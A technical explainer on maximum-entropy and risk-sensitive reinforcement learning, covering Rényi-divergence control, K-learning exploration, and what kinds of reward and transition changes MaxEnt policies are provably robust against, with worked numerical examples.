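The two parameters also have different effects when the agent solves the problem repeatedly, using each solution as the next reference policy. Bhole and colleagues proved that each round does at least as well as the one before, as measured by the objective without the policy penalty. In the example, with α = 1 and θ = 1, the chance of gambling starts at 50% and falls to 21%, 7% and then 2%. With θ = −1, it rises to 79%, 93% and then 98%. A larger α would slow both sequences without changing where they end, so α acts as a step size here, and θ alone determines whether the agent ends up cautious or reckless.

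### The linear case

Bhole and colleagues single out the case in which their two weights are equal. In the notation used here, this means θ = −1/α. Since α is positive, θ is negative, so the agent in this case is always risk-seeking.

The attraction is computational. Let z(s) = exp(V(s)/α). The two equations then collapse into one:

z(s) = Σ π₀(a|s) exp(r/α) Σ P(s′|s,a) z(s′)

Each z is now a weighted sum of the z values of the possible next states, with no maximum or logarithm. For any other θ, z is raised to the power −αθ inside the sum over next states, and that sum is raised to the power −1/(αθ), which makes the equation nonlinear unless the next state is certain.

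Linearity has two practical benefits. First, z(s) equals the average of exp(G/α) over runs of the reference policy, so an engineer can estimate it by simulating many runs, without working backward through the states. Second, an engineer can combine solutions to existing tasks to solve certain new ones. Suppose a robot has one optimal policy for reaching the front door and another for reaching the back door. If the final reward for a new task is a log-sum-exp of the two tasks' final rewards, the optimal policy is a mixture of the two policies, with proportions that depend on the state. Researchers had already found both properties in *path integral control*, a method that computes controls by sampling trajectories. Bhole and colleagues extended them to the wider set of problems with θ = −1/α.

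The drawback is that the agent no longer distinguishes its own choices from luck. In the coin-flip example, the reference policy takes the safe payment half the time, wins the gamble a quarter of the time and loses it a quarter of the time. Averaging exp(G) over these outcomes gives 6.47, and its logarithm is 1.87, the value in the last row of the table. The tilted distribution assigns 21.0% to the safe payment, 77.6% to winning and 1.4% to losing. An agent that follows this policy gambles 79% of the time, but the coin is still fair, so it loses in about 39.5% of episodes instead of the 1.4% in the tilted distribution.

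Exact inference in Levine's method gives the same policy. The method represents the assumption that the agent behaved optimally as an imaginary event at each step, called "optimality", whose probability is proportional to the exponential of the reward. Given that this event occurs at every step, the probability of a run is proportional to its original probability times exp(G). Bhole and colleagues show that the resulting policy is exactly the one for θ = −1/α. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the policy seeks risk because the agent implicitly assumes it can influence the environment's transitions.

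### Rényi control as inference

In the coin-flip example, no policy can produce the target tilted distribution, because a fair coin cannot win 77.6% of the time and lose only 1.4% of the time. The agent must choose the policy whose outcomes are closest to the target, and that choice depends on how one measures closeness.

One measure is the KL divergence of the policy's outcomes from the target. It averages over the policy's outcomes, so it heavily penalizes frequent losses, to which the target gives almost no probability. Minimizing it gives the MaxEnt policy, which gambles half the time. The reverse measure, the KL divergence of the target from the policy's outcomes, averages over the target, where losses are rare and so contribute little. Minimizing it gives the policy of the linear case, which gambles 79% of the time, as the target does.

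Ito and Kashima replaced the first measure with the *Rényi divergence*, a family that includes it. For a positive order ρ other than 1, the Rényi divergence of p from q is

D_ρ(p ‖ q) = (1/(ρ − 1)) log E_p[(p/q)^(ρ − 1)]

As ρ approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. Ito and Kashima proved that minimizing the Rényi divergence of order 1 + αθ between the policy's runs and the target is equivalent to maximizing

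−(1/θ) log E[ exp(−θ Σₜ ( rₜ − α log π(aₜ|sₜ) )) ]

This is the entropic-risk objective with an extra term added to each reward, −α log π(a|s), which is larger for less likely actions. The average of that term is α times the policy entropy, so the objective becomes MaxEnt as θ goes to zero. For other values of θ, the term is inside the exponential and, as Ito and Kashima note, no longer acts as an entropy. The optimal policy still satisfies the two-weight recursion above, with a uniform reference and a constant that has no effect when every state has the same number of actions.

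At α = 1, an order of 2 corresponds to θ = 1, and the closest policy in the example gambles 21% of the time. An order of 1 gives 50%. As the order falls toward zero, θ falls toward −1 and the chance of gambling rises toward 79%. Ito and Kashima proved that, in general, the optimal policy approaches the one obtained by conditioning on optimality as θ approaches −1/α. With random transitions, that policy is risk-seeking. Earlier work had left open what objective it optimized.

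The order has to stay positive, so θ must stay above −1/α. This limit is needed because −α log π has no upper bound. If the agent takes some action with a tiny probability ε, the action contributes a term proportional to ε^(1 + αθ) to the average exponential. When 1 + αθ is negative, this term grows without bound as ε shrinks, so an agent that is too risk-seeking could give itself an infinite value by making some of its actions extremely improbable.

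When the environment is random, the two parameters generally interact. For linear systems with bell-curve noise and quadratic costs, the kind Jacobson studied in 1973, Ito and Kashima found that the average action is the same as that of a risk-sensitive controller without a policy penalty. The policy adds bell-curve randomness around this average, and the amount shrinks as risk aversion rises. In other problems, the penalty can also change the average action.

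*Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization* (Kataoka, Teranishi and Fujisaki, 2026) extended the equivalence to systems that change continuously in time. The order is again one plus the temperature times θ, but the result requires two more conditions. The controls and the noise must act on the system through the same channels, as when a motor and the wind both push a vehicle sideways. The control cost must also have a specific form, which includes the order and is lower where the noise is stronger. An engineer who has fixed the control cost and the temperature therefore can't freely choose an attitude to risk.

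### Why the policies agree when the environment is deterministic

If each action has only one possible next state, the second player in the two-weight problem has no choice to make. P̃ cannot give probability to a state that P rules out, so P̃ must equal P. The logarithm and the exponential in the equation for Q(s,a) cancel, leaving Q(s,a) = r + V(s′), and θ disappears from the recursion.

Ito and Kashima used this to prove that, with deterministic transitions, the MaxEnt policy also maximizes their risk-sensitive objective for every θ above −1/α. This was not obvious, because the MaxEnt policy is random, so the agent's return varies even though the transitions are deterministic. The result is weaker support for using MaxEnt to handle risk than it first appears.

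The explanation is that the payment for unlikely actions exactly cancels the variation in return. Under the MaxEnt policy, Q(s,a) − α log π(a|s) = V(s) for every action. Substituting for Q gives

r − α log π(a|s) = V(s) − V(s′)

Adding this up over an episode cancels every intermediate value and leaves

G − α Σₜ log π(aₜ|sₜ) = V(s₀)

where s₀ is the starting state and V is zero once the episode ends. The left-hand side is the same on every run. An agent that receives the same total every time has no risk to like or dislike, so its certainty equivalent is V(s₀) for every θ.

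Without the coin, a policy can achieve the tilted distribution, and the MaxEnt policy produces it exactly. For any policy, the risk-sensitive objective equals V(s₀) minus α times the Rényi divergence of order 1 + αθ from the tilted distribution. When the order is positive, this divergence is never negative and is zero only when the policy matches that distribution, so no policy does better than the MaxEnt policy.

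For example, when α = 1, a MaxEnt agent choosing between the two buttons with rewards of 3 and −1 presses the better one 98.2% of the time. The better button gives it 3 plus a bonus of 0.018 for the unlikeliness of the action, and the other gives it −1 plus a bonus of 4.018, so both total 3.018.

However, the return itself still varies, and one episode in 56 ends with −1. An ordinary entropic-risk objective depends only on the return. At θ = 5, its value is −0.20 for this policy and 3 for always pressing the better button. The theorem therefore does not show that a MaxEnt agent avoids bad returns, even in a deterministic environment. The agent is indifferent to the occasional −1 because its objective adds about four units of reward for doing something unlikely, but people affected by the outcome don't receive that bonus.

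Ito and Kashima suggest that the equivalence offers some insight into the robustness of MaxEnt. However, the equivalence is weak support for the claim that MaxEnt policies are cautious, because the same policy also solves the problem for negative values of θ and is therefore optimal for both risk-averse and risk-seeking agents.

The result also depends on the form of the entropy term. In a second version of the objective, Ito and Kashima replaced −α log π with a Rényi entropy, a generalization of ordinary policy entropy. At α = 1, the MaxEnt policy is still optimal for a single decision at any θ, but it may not be over several steps. In the earlier example of a direct route and a junction with nine exits, a MaxEnt agent takes the direct route 10% of the time. With the Rényi entropy, the agent takes it 1% of the time at θ = 0.5 and 25% of the time at θ = −1, even though the environment is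 deterministic.

When the environment is random, the MaxEnt agent's total is no longer the same in every run. It equals V(s₀) plus, for each step, the difference between the value of the state the agent reached and the average value of the states it might have reached. In the choice between the safe payment and the fair gamble, the total is 1.69 for the safe payment, 3.69 for a win and −0.31 for a loss. The bonus for unlikely actions removes the variation that comes from the agent's choice, but not the coin's variation of plus or minus 2, which is the part of the risk that θ applies to.

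Ito and Kashima also tested a risk-sensitive version of soft actor-critic on a simulated pendulum. They trained policies on a pendulum of length 1, then ran one policy for each value of the risk parameter θ on pendulums of length 1.25 and 1.5 without retraining. Costs rose less for the more risk-averse policies. At length 1.5, ordinary soft actor-critic had a second cluster of high-cost episodes, while the costs at θ = 0.02 hardly changed. Training failed when |θ| exceeded about 0.03 because the exponentials became numerically unstable.

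This result is puzzling given the theorem, because the standard pendulum simulation starts from a random position but has no randomness afterward, so the ideal policy should be the same for every risk parameter. The differences probably come from approximations in training. When a neural network can't represent the ideal policy exactly, the risk parameter affects which imperfect policy counts as closest to it. Chance differences between training runs could also have contributed, since the experiment used only one selected policy for each parameter. The experiment is evidence that the modified algorithm can help when the environment changes, but it does not show that the ideal policies differ in risk sensitivity.

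### K-learning and uncertainty about the environment

So far, the tilted variables have been actions and chance events whose odds the agent knows. An agent can also be uncertain about the odds themselves. Someone who repeatedly flips a biased coin becomes more certain about its bias, but the next flip remains as random as before (O'Donoghue, 2018, *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*). Researchers call uncertainty about the bias *epistemic* and the randomness of the flip *aleatoric*.

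*Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues, 2016) presents a recursion with one weight for the policy and another for the agent's beliefs about the environment. The belief weight can make the agent optimistic or pessimistic, and in the most pessimistic limit the agent plans for the worst model it considers possible. Within each model, the agent still takes a plain average over next states.

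Suppose one machine pays 3 or −1 depending on the toss of a coin that the agent knows to be fair. This machine is worth 1 whatever the belief weight, because there is only one model to consider. A second machine pays the same amount every time, but the agent thinks that amount is equally likely to be 3 or −1. With a belief weight of one, an optimistic agent values the second machine at 2.325 and a pessimistic agent values it at −0.325. The two machines offer the same odds on a single play. Over many plays, optimism can help by leading the agent to try the second machine, since one try is enough to learn which amount it always pays.

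O'Donoghue's algorithm, *K-learning*, uses this kind of optimism to explore. The agent starts with beliefs about the possible environments and updates them after each episode. For each action, let Q\* be the true optimal value, which the agent does not know. The agent summarizes its beliefs about Q\* by a certainty equivalent,

K = α log E[exp(Q\*/α)]

where the average is over its beliefs. This is entropic risk with θ = −1/α, the same relationship between the parameters as in the linear case, but with beliefs in place of the environment's randomness. O'Donoghue chose exponential utility because it is the only kind for which the certainty equivalent of a sum of independent gambles always equals the sum of their certainty equivalents. A backward calculation needs this property in order to separate the immediate reward from later ones.

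For a single decision where the agent's beliefs about Q\* form a bell curve, K is the mean plus the variance divided by 2α. Suppose one button is known to give an average reward of 1, and the agent's beliefs about a second button's average reward have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. At α = 1, the second button has a K of 1.5, and the agent presses it 62% of the time. Once experience has reduced the variance to 0.1, K is 1.05 and the probability is 51%. A button known to give 3 or −1 with equal probability would have a K of 1 and get no bonus.

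The log-sum-exp over actions follows from a simple inequality. The agent wants the certainty equivalent of its *best* action, but it does not know which action is best. The exponential of the largest of several numbers is at most the sum of all their exponentials. Hence

α log E[exp(max Q\*/α)] ≤ α log Σ exp(K/α)

The right-hand side is a soft value. By the Gibbs identity, it equals the maximum over policies of the average K plus α times the policy entropy. The entropy term therefore comes from a bound on a risk-seeking objective rather than from a separate goal. The agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(K/α), as in soft Q-learning.

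For tasks with several steps, calculating K exactly is hard, so O'Donoghue derived an upper bound that the agent can compute by working backward. At each step, the agent adds the expected reward, a bonus that shrinks as it gains experience with that action, and the plain average of the soft values of the next states. K-learning either lowers α roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of episodes or chooses it by solving an optimization problem. In the limit of no uncertainty, the bonus and the softness vanish, and the agent maximizes ordinary expected return.

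O'Donoghue proved that the agent's expected *regret*, its total shortfall compared with the best policy, is at most proportional to L^(3/2) √(SAT), ignoring logarithmic factors. L is the episode length, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T the total number of steps. Because the bound grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per step goes to zero as T increases. The bound is within a factor of √L of the best any algorithm can achieve, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

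An experiment compared K-learning with soft Q-learning on the DeepSea task, in which an agent descends a grid one row at a time, moving left or right. Moving right carries a small average penalty, and the only positive average reward is in the bottom right corner, which the agent reaches only by moving right every time. On a grid of depth 50, an agent that moved left or right uniformly at random would succeed about once in 10¹⁵ episodes. Soft Q-learning failed to solve grids deeper than 14 within 100,000 episodes. After 1,000 episodes at depth 50, K-learning was consistently collecting the reward, while soft Q-learning had not got halfway across the grid.

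Both algorithms use a log-sum-exp and choose actions with exponential weights, but soft Q-learning keeps its temperature fixed and has no bonus for uncertainty, so its values give it no reason to visit a state it has never seen. *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023), which adapts the idea to neural networks, describes entropy regularization alone as "local dithering" and adds a tuned uncertainty bonus to make the agent explore further.

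## Against which changes is a maximum-entropy policy robust?

Calling a policy robust is not very informative unless we specify which changes it can withstand and how well it performs under them. The set of permitted changes is called the *robust set*. Researchers usually test a policy by imagining an adversary who knows the policy and picks the worst change in this set. For MaxEnt policies, there are exact theorems about an adversary who changes the rewards, but much weaker ones about an adversary who changes the transition probabilities. Neither adversary controls the random outcomes within a single episode.

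### Changed rewards

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, studied an adversary who replaces each reward r(a) with another value r̃(a). For a single decision with a finite number of actions, the adversary must satisfy

Σ exp((r(a) − r̃(a))/α) ≤ 1

By their Theorem 4.1, the lowest average reward a policy can get from this adversary equals its MaxEnt objective. Maximizing this objective therefore selects the policy with the highest worst-case average reward. The theorem assumes that rewards are finite and that the policy gives every action some probability. In longer tasks, the limit on the adversary's changes applies to an average over the states the policy visits, so the adversary can make large changes in some states if it makes small ones in others.

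Eysenbach and Levine showed only that a suitable limit exists. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025) included the adversary's budget explicitly in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*. In their version, the equality is exact when the limit is 1, as above, and giving the adversary an extra budget of ε lowers the guaranteed reward by ε.

The worst-case reward follows from a short argument. Let q(a) = exp((r(a) − r̃(a))/α), so that the adversary's limit is that the q values sum to at most 1. The adversary wants the average fall in reward, α Σ π(a) log q(a), to be as large as possible. Because a KL divergence is never negative, no choice of q beats q = π. The worst-case reward is therefore

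r̃(a) = r(a) − α log π(a)

and its average under the policy is the average of r plus α times the entropy, as the theorem requires.

One of Eysenbach and Levine's examples has two actions with rewards of 2 and 1. At α = 1, the MaxEnt policy takes the first action with probability 0.731 and the second with probability 0.269. The worst-case rewards are 2 − log 0.731 and 1 − log 0.269, which both equal 2.313. Brekelmans and colleagues explain that they are equal because the agent and the adversary are at an equilibrium of a game, where the agent can't gain by switching to either action.

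### Why the training reward is missing from the set

Oddly, the adversary in this example has raised both rewards. The policy earns 1.731 on the rewards it was trained on, well below the supposed worst case of 2.313. This is possible because the training rewards are not in the robust set. Leaving both rewards unchanged makes each exponential equal to 1, and their sum of 2 exceeds the limit.

Brekelmans and colleagues proved that this always happens with an ordinary entropy bonus: the worst-case change never lowers the reward of any action. They recommend analyzing the KL penalty with a uniform reference policy instead. The adversary's limit then becomes

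Σ π₀(a) exp((r(a) − r̃(a))/α) ≤ 1

and the worst-case reward is r(a) − α log(π(a)/π₀(a)). The optimal policy stays the same, but the guarantee changes.

| | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 2 | 1 |
| Probability under the policy | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Worst-case reward, entropy bonus | 2.313 | 2.313 |
| Worst-case reward, KL penalty | 1.620 | 1.620 |

With the KL penalty, the adversary lowers the better reward and raises the worse one. Leaving both rewards unchanged now gives a sum of exactly 1, so the training reward is in the set, on its boundary. The policy gets 1.731 on that reward, which is above the guaranteed 1.620, as it should be.

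Other policies have weaker guarantees against the same adversary. Tossing a coin guarantees 1.5. Always taking the first action guarantees only 1.307. The adversary can lower that action's reward by almost 0.693 if it raises the other action's reward enormously, and the agent never collects that larger reward because it never takes the other action. In this limited sense, the MaxEnt policy is the most robust choice.

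The effect of temperature also differs between the two versions. Eysenbach and Levine found, somewhat to their surprise, that raising the temperature α shrinks the robust set. In their version, an adversary that changes both rewards equally has to raise them by at least α log 2, so a higher temperature excludes more small changes. Brekelmans and colleagues found that with the KL penalty, a higher temperature enlarges the set. The next table shows this for the same two actions.

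| α | Upper limit on the fall in one reward | Rise in the second reward needed before the first can fall by 0.5 | Guaranteed average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 1.05 | 1.620 |
| 2 | 1.39 | 0.67 | 1.562 |
| 10 | 6.93 | 0.53 | 1.512 |

The guarantee is weaker for the larger set. Eysenbach and Levine make the related point that covering more reward functions is not always desirable, because a policy that must be robust to everything may have to do nothing.

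### How far can one reward fall?

The third column of the table follows from a restriction on the adversary, which can lower one reward only if it raises another in the same state. If it lowered one and raised none, every term in the KL version of the limit would be at least π₀(a) and one would be larger, so the sum would exceed 1. The set therefore excludes the case where an engineer has overestimated one reward and got the others right.

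Even with unlimited rises elsewhere, there is a ceiling on how far a single reward can fall. No term in the sum can exceed 1, so π₀(a) exp((r(a) − r̃(a))/α) ≤ 1. Taking logarithms gives

r(a) − r̃(a) ≤ α log(1/π₀(a))

With a uniform reference policy, the ceiling is 0.69α for two actions and 4.6α for a hundred. The set therefore excludes a large error about one action unless the temperature is high or the reference policy rarely takes that action.

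A MaxEnt policy can perform very badly when the error in the reward falls outside the set. Suppose the second action in the example actually gives a reward of −99 instead of 1. The MaxEnt policy takes it 26.9% of the time and averages −25.2, whereas a policy that always took the first action would still get 2. The loss comes from the same randomness that protects the agent when the first action's reward is overestimated.

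The worst-case reward changes also differ from the ones a safety engineer would worry about most. Brekelmans and colleagues showed that for the optimal policy the worst-case fall in an action's reward equals Q(s,a) − V(s), so the adversary lowers the reward for actions that look better than the state's soft value and raises it for those that look worse. They trained an agent on a grid where it gained 5 points for collecting a pill and lost 1 point for stepping in water. Next to the goal, the worst-case adversary lowered the reward for moving toward the pill and raised the reward for moving toward the water, which means the agent was hedging against the water being less bad than it seemed.

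*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) derives a similar duality for a broad class of convex penalties, and the result also covers soft actor-critic. It describes the adversary's reward changes in terms of state values instead of the agent's policy. Brekelmans and colleagues proved that the two descriptions give the same reward changes at the optimum.

### Choosing the errors first

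One can also start with a set of plausible reward errors and ask which penalty would protect against them. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) proves that protecting against any reward uncertainty of the kind it considers is equivalent to adding a penalty on the policy. The penalty is the largest average loss that an error in the set can cause for that policy.

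In the two-action example, suppose the squares of the two reward errors add up to at most 4. This set includes a fall of 2 in either reward with no rise in the other. The worst error in the set lowers a policy's average reward by 2√(Σ π(a)²), which is 2 for a policy that always takes the same action and 1.41 for a coin toss. The best policy against this set takes the first action 69% of the time and guarantees an average reward of 0.177. The MaxEnt policy at α = 1 guarantees almost as much, 0.173. It therefore offers some protection against a one-sided error here, but this guarantee is much lower than the 1.620 that holds within its own set.

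Derman and colleagues also associate a robust set with the KL penalty. Brekelmans and colleagues describe that set as box-shaped and smaller than their own, although both sets give the same worst-case objective. Because one objective can have more than one robust set, a claim that an agent is "robust to reward errors" is incomplete unless the set is specified.

Eysenbach and Levine tried to make a MaxEnt policy robust to a chosen collection of reward functions. They searched for a training reward whose robust set contains the whole collection, then trained a MaxEnt policy on that reward. On ten problems with five actions and five possible reward functions each, the resulting policies averaged 91% of the best possible worst-case reward. A uniformly random policy achieved 60%, and a policy that maximized the lowest reward listed for each action achieved 56%. The method requires the engineer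 to specify the possible rewards beforehand, and the agent may train on a reward that is not one of them.

An earlier paper, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019), describes a problem in which randomness helps even without an adversary. An agent keeps attempting a task until it succeeds, but does not know which of several behaviors counts as success. Suppose a cookie is in the left jar with probability 0.8 and in the right jar with probability 0.2. An agent that always looks in the left jar never finds the cookie if it is in the right one, so its expected number of attempts is infinite. The best fixed policy chooses each jar with probability proportional to the square root of its chance of holding the cookie. It looks left two thirds of the time and needs 1.8 attempts on average. MaxEnt produces this policy if the reward for each jar is half the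 logarithm of the probability that it holds the cookie.

The example depends on the agent using the same policy on every attempt. An agent that remembered looking in the left jar would try the right one next, so it would need only 1.2 attempts on average without randomizing.

### Changed transition probabilities

The second adversary changes the effects of actions rather than the rewards. For example, a tire may have less grip than it had in training, or an object may be heavier. Eysenbach and Levine's Theorem 4.2 covers this adversary. Unlike the reward theorem, it gives a lower bound rather than an equality, requires training on a different reward, and has a robust set that is harder to interpret.

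Let J(π; p, r) be the MaxEnt objective at α = 1 for a policy π, transition probabilities p and a reward r, which must be positive. For an episode of T steps, the theorem states that

min over p̃ of J(π; p̃, r) ≥ exp( J(π; p, r̄) + log T )

where p̃ ranges over the altered transition probabilities in the set. The reward on the right-hand side is what Eysenbach and Levine call the *pessimistic* reward,

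r̄ = (1/T) log r + H(s′|s,a)

where H(s′|s,a) is the entropy of the next state. To get a policy that earns a high r under altered transitions, an engineer should therefore train it with an entropy bonus on r̄. They state explicitly that MaxEnt is not robust with respect to the reward it trains on.

The proof converts changes in the transitions into changes in the reward. It starts with the logarithm of the average return under p̃ and rewrites that average as one under the original p, with each transition weighted by p̃/p. Because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, this gives a lower bound in which each weight becomes an added term, log(p̃/p), that acts as a reward the adversary can choose. The argument for changed rewards then applies to the action and the next state together. This produces two entropies, the policy's and the environment's, which is why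 the environment's entropy appears in r̄.

The two parts of the pessimistic reward can favor different actions. Suppose an episode has two steps. In the first, the agent gets a reward of 1 and chooses between a safe route to a state worth 10 and a risky route that leads with equal probability to a state worth 19 or one worth 1. Both routes have the same average reward. The logarithmic part is larger for the safe route, at ½ log 10 = 1.15 compared with 0.74 for the risky one. But the risky route also earns 0.69 for the entropy of the next state, which brings its total to 1.43, so an agent maximizing the pessimistic reward chooses the risky route.

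Eysenbach and Levine explain that states with random transitions should be harder for the adversary to exploit. Preferring such states is a reasonable defense against an adversary who changes the transition probabilities, but it is the opposite of caution about the existing probabilities. If transitions are equally random for every state and action, the entropy term is constant and can be dropped. Otherwise, as they acknowledge, calculating the pessimistic reward requires a model of the environment.

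### Which transition changes are in the set?

The set in Theorem 4.2 limits the average, over the policy's experience, of

Σₜ log Σ p(s′|sₜ,a)/p̃(s′|sₜ,a)

where the inner sum covers all actions and next states. The ratio is large when the adversary makes a likely transition rare. Because the average depends on where the policy goes, two policies trained in the same environment have different robust sets. The adversary can spend its budget on a few large changes or many small ones.

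If the adversary makes a possible transition impossible at a state the policy visits, for example by putting a wall across a corridor, the ratio is infinite and the change is outside the set. Eysenbach and Levine found a similar restriction in an example with bell-curve noise. The penalty there is infinite if the adversary keeps the original amount of noise, so it has to make the environment noisier before it can shift where the agent ends up. They also point out that their set differs from the KL and H-infinity sets that are standard in robust control, and that MaxEnt may not be robust to those.

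The bound also needs a correction for the size of the set. Suppose an episode has one step, with two actions that both give a reward of 1 and lead to the only possible next state. A policy that chooses between them by tossing a coin has an entropy of 0.693, so the right-hand side of the theorem is exp(0.693) = 2. But the left-hand side is only 1.693, even including the entropy bonus. The formula omits the adversary's budget, which the proof drops when it replaces the limit on the adversary with a penalty. Ashlag and colleagues keep the budget in a related bound and subtract it inside the exponential. Including the unaltered environment in the set takes a budget of log 2, so doing the same here gives exp(0.693 − 0.693) = 1, which is the reward the policy earns.

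Eysenbach and Levine also show that the budget is at least T times the average policy entropy. They conclude that a larger entropy coefficient gives a larger robust set, and that software that tunes the coefficient to keep entropy above a minimum also sets a minimum size for the set. Under the correction, which subtracts the budget, a larger set also means a weaker guarantee, as it did for rewards.

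### Obstacles, displaced holes and heavier robots

Eysenbach and Levine's simulations are better evidence for MaxEnt than the transition theorem is. After training a robot arm to push a puck to a goal, they added an obstacle. Ordinary reinforcement learning had learned a single route and almost always hit the obstacle. Soft actor-critic had learned many routes, so the puck often went around it.

If an adversary closes whichever route the delivery robot uses more, a robot that always takes the bridge never arrives, whereas one that tosses a coin to choose between the bridge and the tunnel arrives half the time. The drawback is that on normal days the coin-tossing robot takes the slower route half the time.

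In a second test, the robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and an algorithm searched for the hole displacement that harmed each policy most. Both policies succeeded nearly every time at small displacements. At 1.5 or 2 centimeters only the MaxEnt policy succeeded, and beyond that neither did. This test is closer to the theorem's adversary than a random disturbance would be, because the search targets the particular policy.

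A third test changed the masses of simulated walking and running robots. Eysenbach and Levine compared MaxEnt with PR-MDP and NR-MDP, two methods designed for robustness that train against an opponent that interferes with the robot. MaxEnt with a large entropy coefficient did at least as well overall and is much simpler. Changes to the other two methods, such as larger networks and more exploration, made little difference except on a hopping robot, where PR-MDP with a larger network did best at high masses.

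Eysenbach and Levine warn that robustness appears only when the entropy coefficient is relatively large. In their experiment, agents with different coefficients all did well without a disturbance, but when the researchers knocked the puck sideways after 20 steps, only the agent with the largest coefficient coped with big displacements. Developers who add a small entropy bonus to stabilize training, or reduce it to almost nothing by the end, shouldn't expect the same robustness.

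In a navigation task with penalized regions near the start, the MaxEnt agent moved predictably past them and became more random later, where mistakes lost little reward. It often got around a new L-shaped obstacle. An ordinary agent with random noise added to its actions could also get around it, but only by straying into the penalized regions. The MaxEnt agent's advantage depends on the reward function describing those regions correctly, because the agent reduces its randomness only where it has learned that mistakes lose a lot of reward.

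The evidence for robustness to changes in reward is less informative. On four standard control tasks, Eysenbach and Levine scored each policy on the worst-case reward, r − log π, and only MaxEnt did well. But the average of that reward is the MaxEnt objective, so the result mainly shows that soft actor-critic maximizes its own objective.

### Why an entropy bonus cannot fully represent changed transitions

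Theorem 4.2 is only a lower bound, and Ashlag and colleagues proved that no entropy bonus can do better in general. Suppose a penalty or bonus Ω depends on the policy and the original transition probabilities but not on the reward. Their theorem states that, unless Ω is zero everywhere, there is no set of altered transitions for which

worst-case return = ordinary return + Ω(π, P)

holds for all rewards. The proof takes one example. If every state and action gives the same reward, changing the transitions can't change the return. The worst case then equals the ordinary return, so Ω must be zero for every policy and every environment.

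This is consistent with Eysenbach and Levine's bound, because a lower bound can be below the true worst case, and in the constant-reward example it usually is. Their bound also takes the logarithm of the reward instead of adding a bonus to the original reward, so it doesn't have the form that the theorem rules out. Ashlag and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same kind in the same paper as their theorem. The theorem excludes an exact match like the one that exists for changed rewards.

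A change in transitions matters only if some next states are better than others. Suppose an adversary can move 10% of the probability from one next state to another. The agent loses 0.6 in expected value if the first state has a value of 10 and the second has a value of 4, but it loses nothing if both have a value of 10. The policy and the transition probabilities can be identical in the two cases, so a formula that uses only those gives the same result for both.

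Derman and colleagues had reached the same conclusion from the other direction. They found that a penalty on the policy accounts only for uncertain rewards, and that uncertain transitions need a penalty that also depends on the value function. Their *twice regularized* method includes both. For a given policy, it exactly matches the worst case over a set of rewards and transitions that the engineer chooses, provided the options in one state do not depend on those selected in others. The longer *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) presents this equivalence as a way to do robust learning with less computation, since the agent no longer has to solve a worst-case problem at every update.

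Entropic risk also passes this test, because its hypothetical adversary responds to the returns. When the reward is constant and the episode length is fixed, all returns are equal, so the penalty is zero, as it should be.

### Spreading actions or spreading states

A policy can be random at every step and still stay close to a single route. Ashlag and colleagues therefore studied a bonus for *state entropy*, which measures how evenly the agent spreads its time over the states it visits. They proved that this bonus, like the one for policy entropy, has an exact robust set for rewards. The worst-case reward change under policy entropy depends on the probability of each action in a state, but under state entropy it also depends on how often the agent visits that state.

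The test used an 8-by-8 grid that was empty during training, with the start and goal in opposite corners. To make the comparison fair, each method was given the largest bonus that reduced its normal performance by less than 5%. The evaluation covered 25 training runs of each method, with 200 episodes per policy, on three kinds of changed grid.

| Change after training | Result |
|---|---|
| A long wall across part of the grid | State entropy did significantly better than policy entropy or no bonus |
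| Seven obstacles scattered at random | Both bonuses helped, and policy entropy did slightly better |
| The goal moved to a random square | Policy entropy helped, and adding state entropy helped more |

State entropy also did substantially better on the puck-pushing task when a wall blocked the usual path. This makes sense because a little randomness in each action is enough to get around a small obstacle, but an agent facing a long wall needs to have learned a different route.

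The puck results seem to conflict with those of Eysenbach and Levine, whose policy-entropy agent often got around an obstacle on the same task, but the two experiments differed in their learning algorithms, where they put the obstacle, and how they chose the size of the bonus. Both compared policy entropy with no bonus or almost none, but only Ashlag and colleagues compared it with state entropy. So policy entropy can help with an obstacle, but how much it helps depends on details that the reward theorem and the transition bound do not cover.

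The agents with a state-entropy bonus also had a policy-entropy bonus, because training was unstable without it. To separate the effects of the two bonuses, Ashlag and colleagues took a trained agent and continued training it for 2 million steps with only the state-entropy bonus. Its policy entropy fell considerably, but it handled the obstacle about as well as before. This suggests that most of the robustness came from having learned several routes, and that randomness in individual actions had mainly helped the agent learn them.

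The agent has to estimate state entropy from complete runs, and the estimate can be poor if there are only a few. An agent that uses only one run at a time can raise the estimate by always following the same long, winding path, which visits many states but offers no alternative if something blocks it. In the puck task, state entropy estimated from too few runs could do worse than policy entropy. Performance in the original environment hardly changed, so a developer who tested only there would not notice the problem.

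### Changed rules and bad luck

All of these adversaries change the description of the environment. Ashlag and colleagues distinguish this kind of robustness from risk aversion, which concerns bad outcomes in an environment that works as described. This is the earlier distinction between uncertainty about a coin's bias and the randomness of its next flip.

The earlier choice between a sure payment of 1 and a fair gamble between 3 and −1 shows why protection against changed rules need not protect against bad luck. The MaxEnt agent takes each option half the time, however wide the gamble. A uniform reference policy does the same, so the worst-case change in reward, α log(π/π₀), is zero for both options. The adversary can change the gamble's average reward, but it cannot distinguish winning from losing. Ashlag and colleagues also proved that an entropy bonus can make CVaR worse by any amount.

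The table lists what each adversary can change. For entropic risk with a positive θ, a policy's value also gives a lower bound on its average return when the rules change. Under any altered probabilities, that return is at least the value minus 1/θ times the KL divergence of the altered probabilities from the original ones.

| Objective | Rewards | Transition probabilities | Luck of one episode |
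|---|---|---|---|
| Policy entropy or a KL penalty | Yes, with an exact guarantee; under the KL version, every fall needs a rise elsewhere | Lower bound only, for a policy-dependent set and a modified reward | No |
| State entropy | Yes, with an exact guarantee | Lower bound only, using the logarithm of the reward | No |
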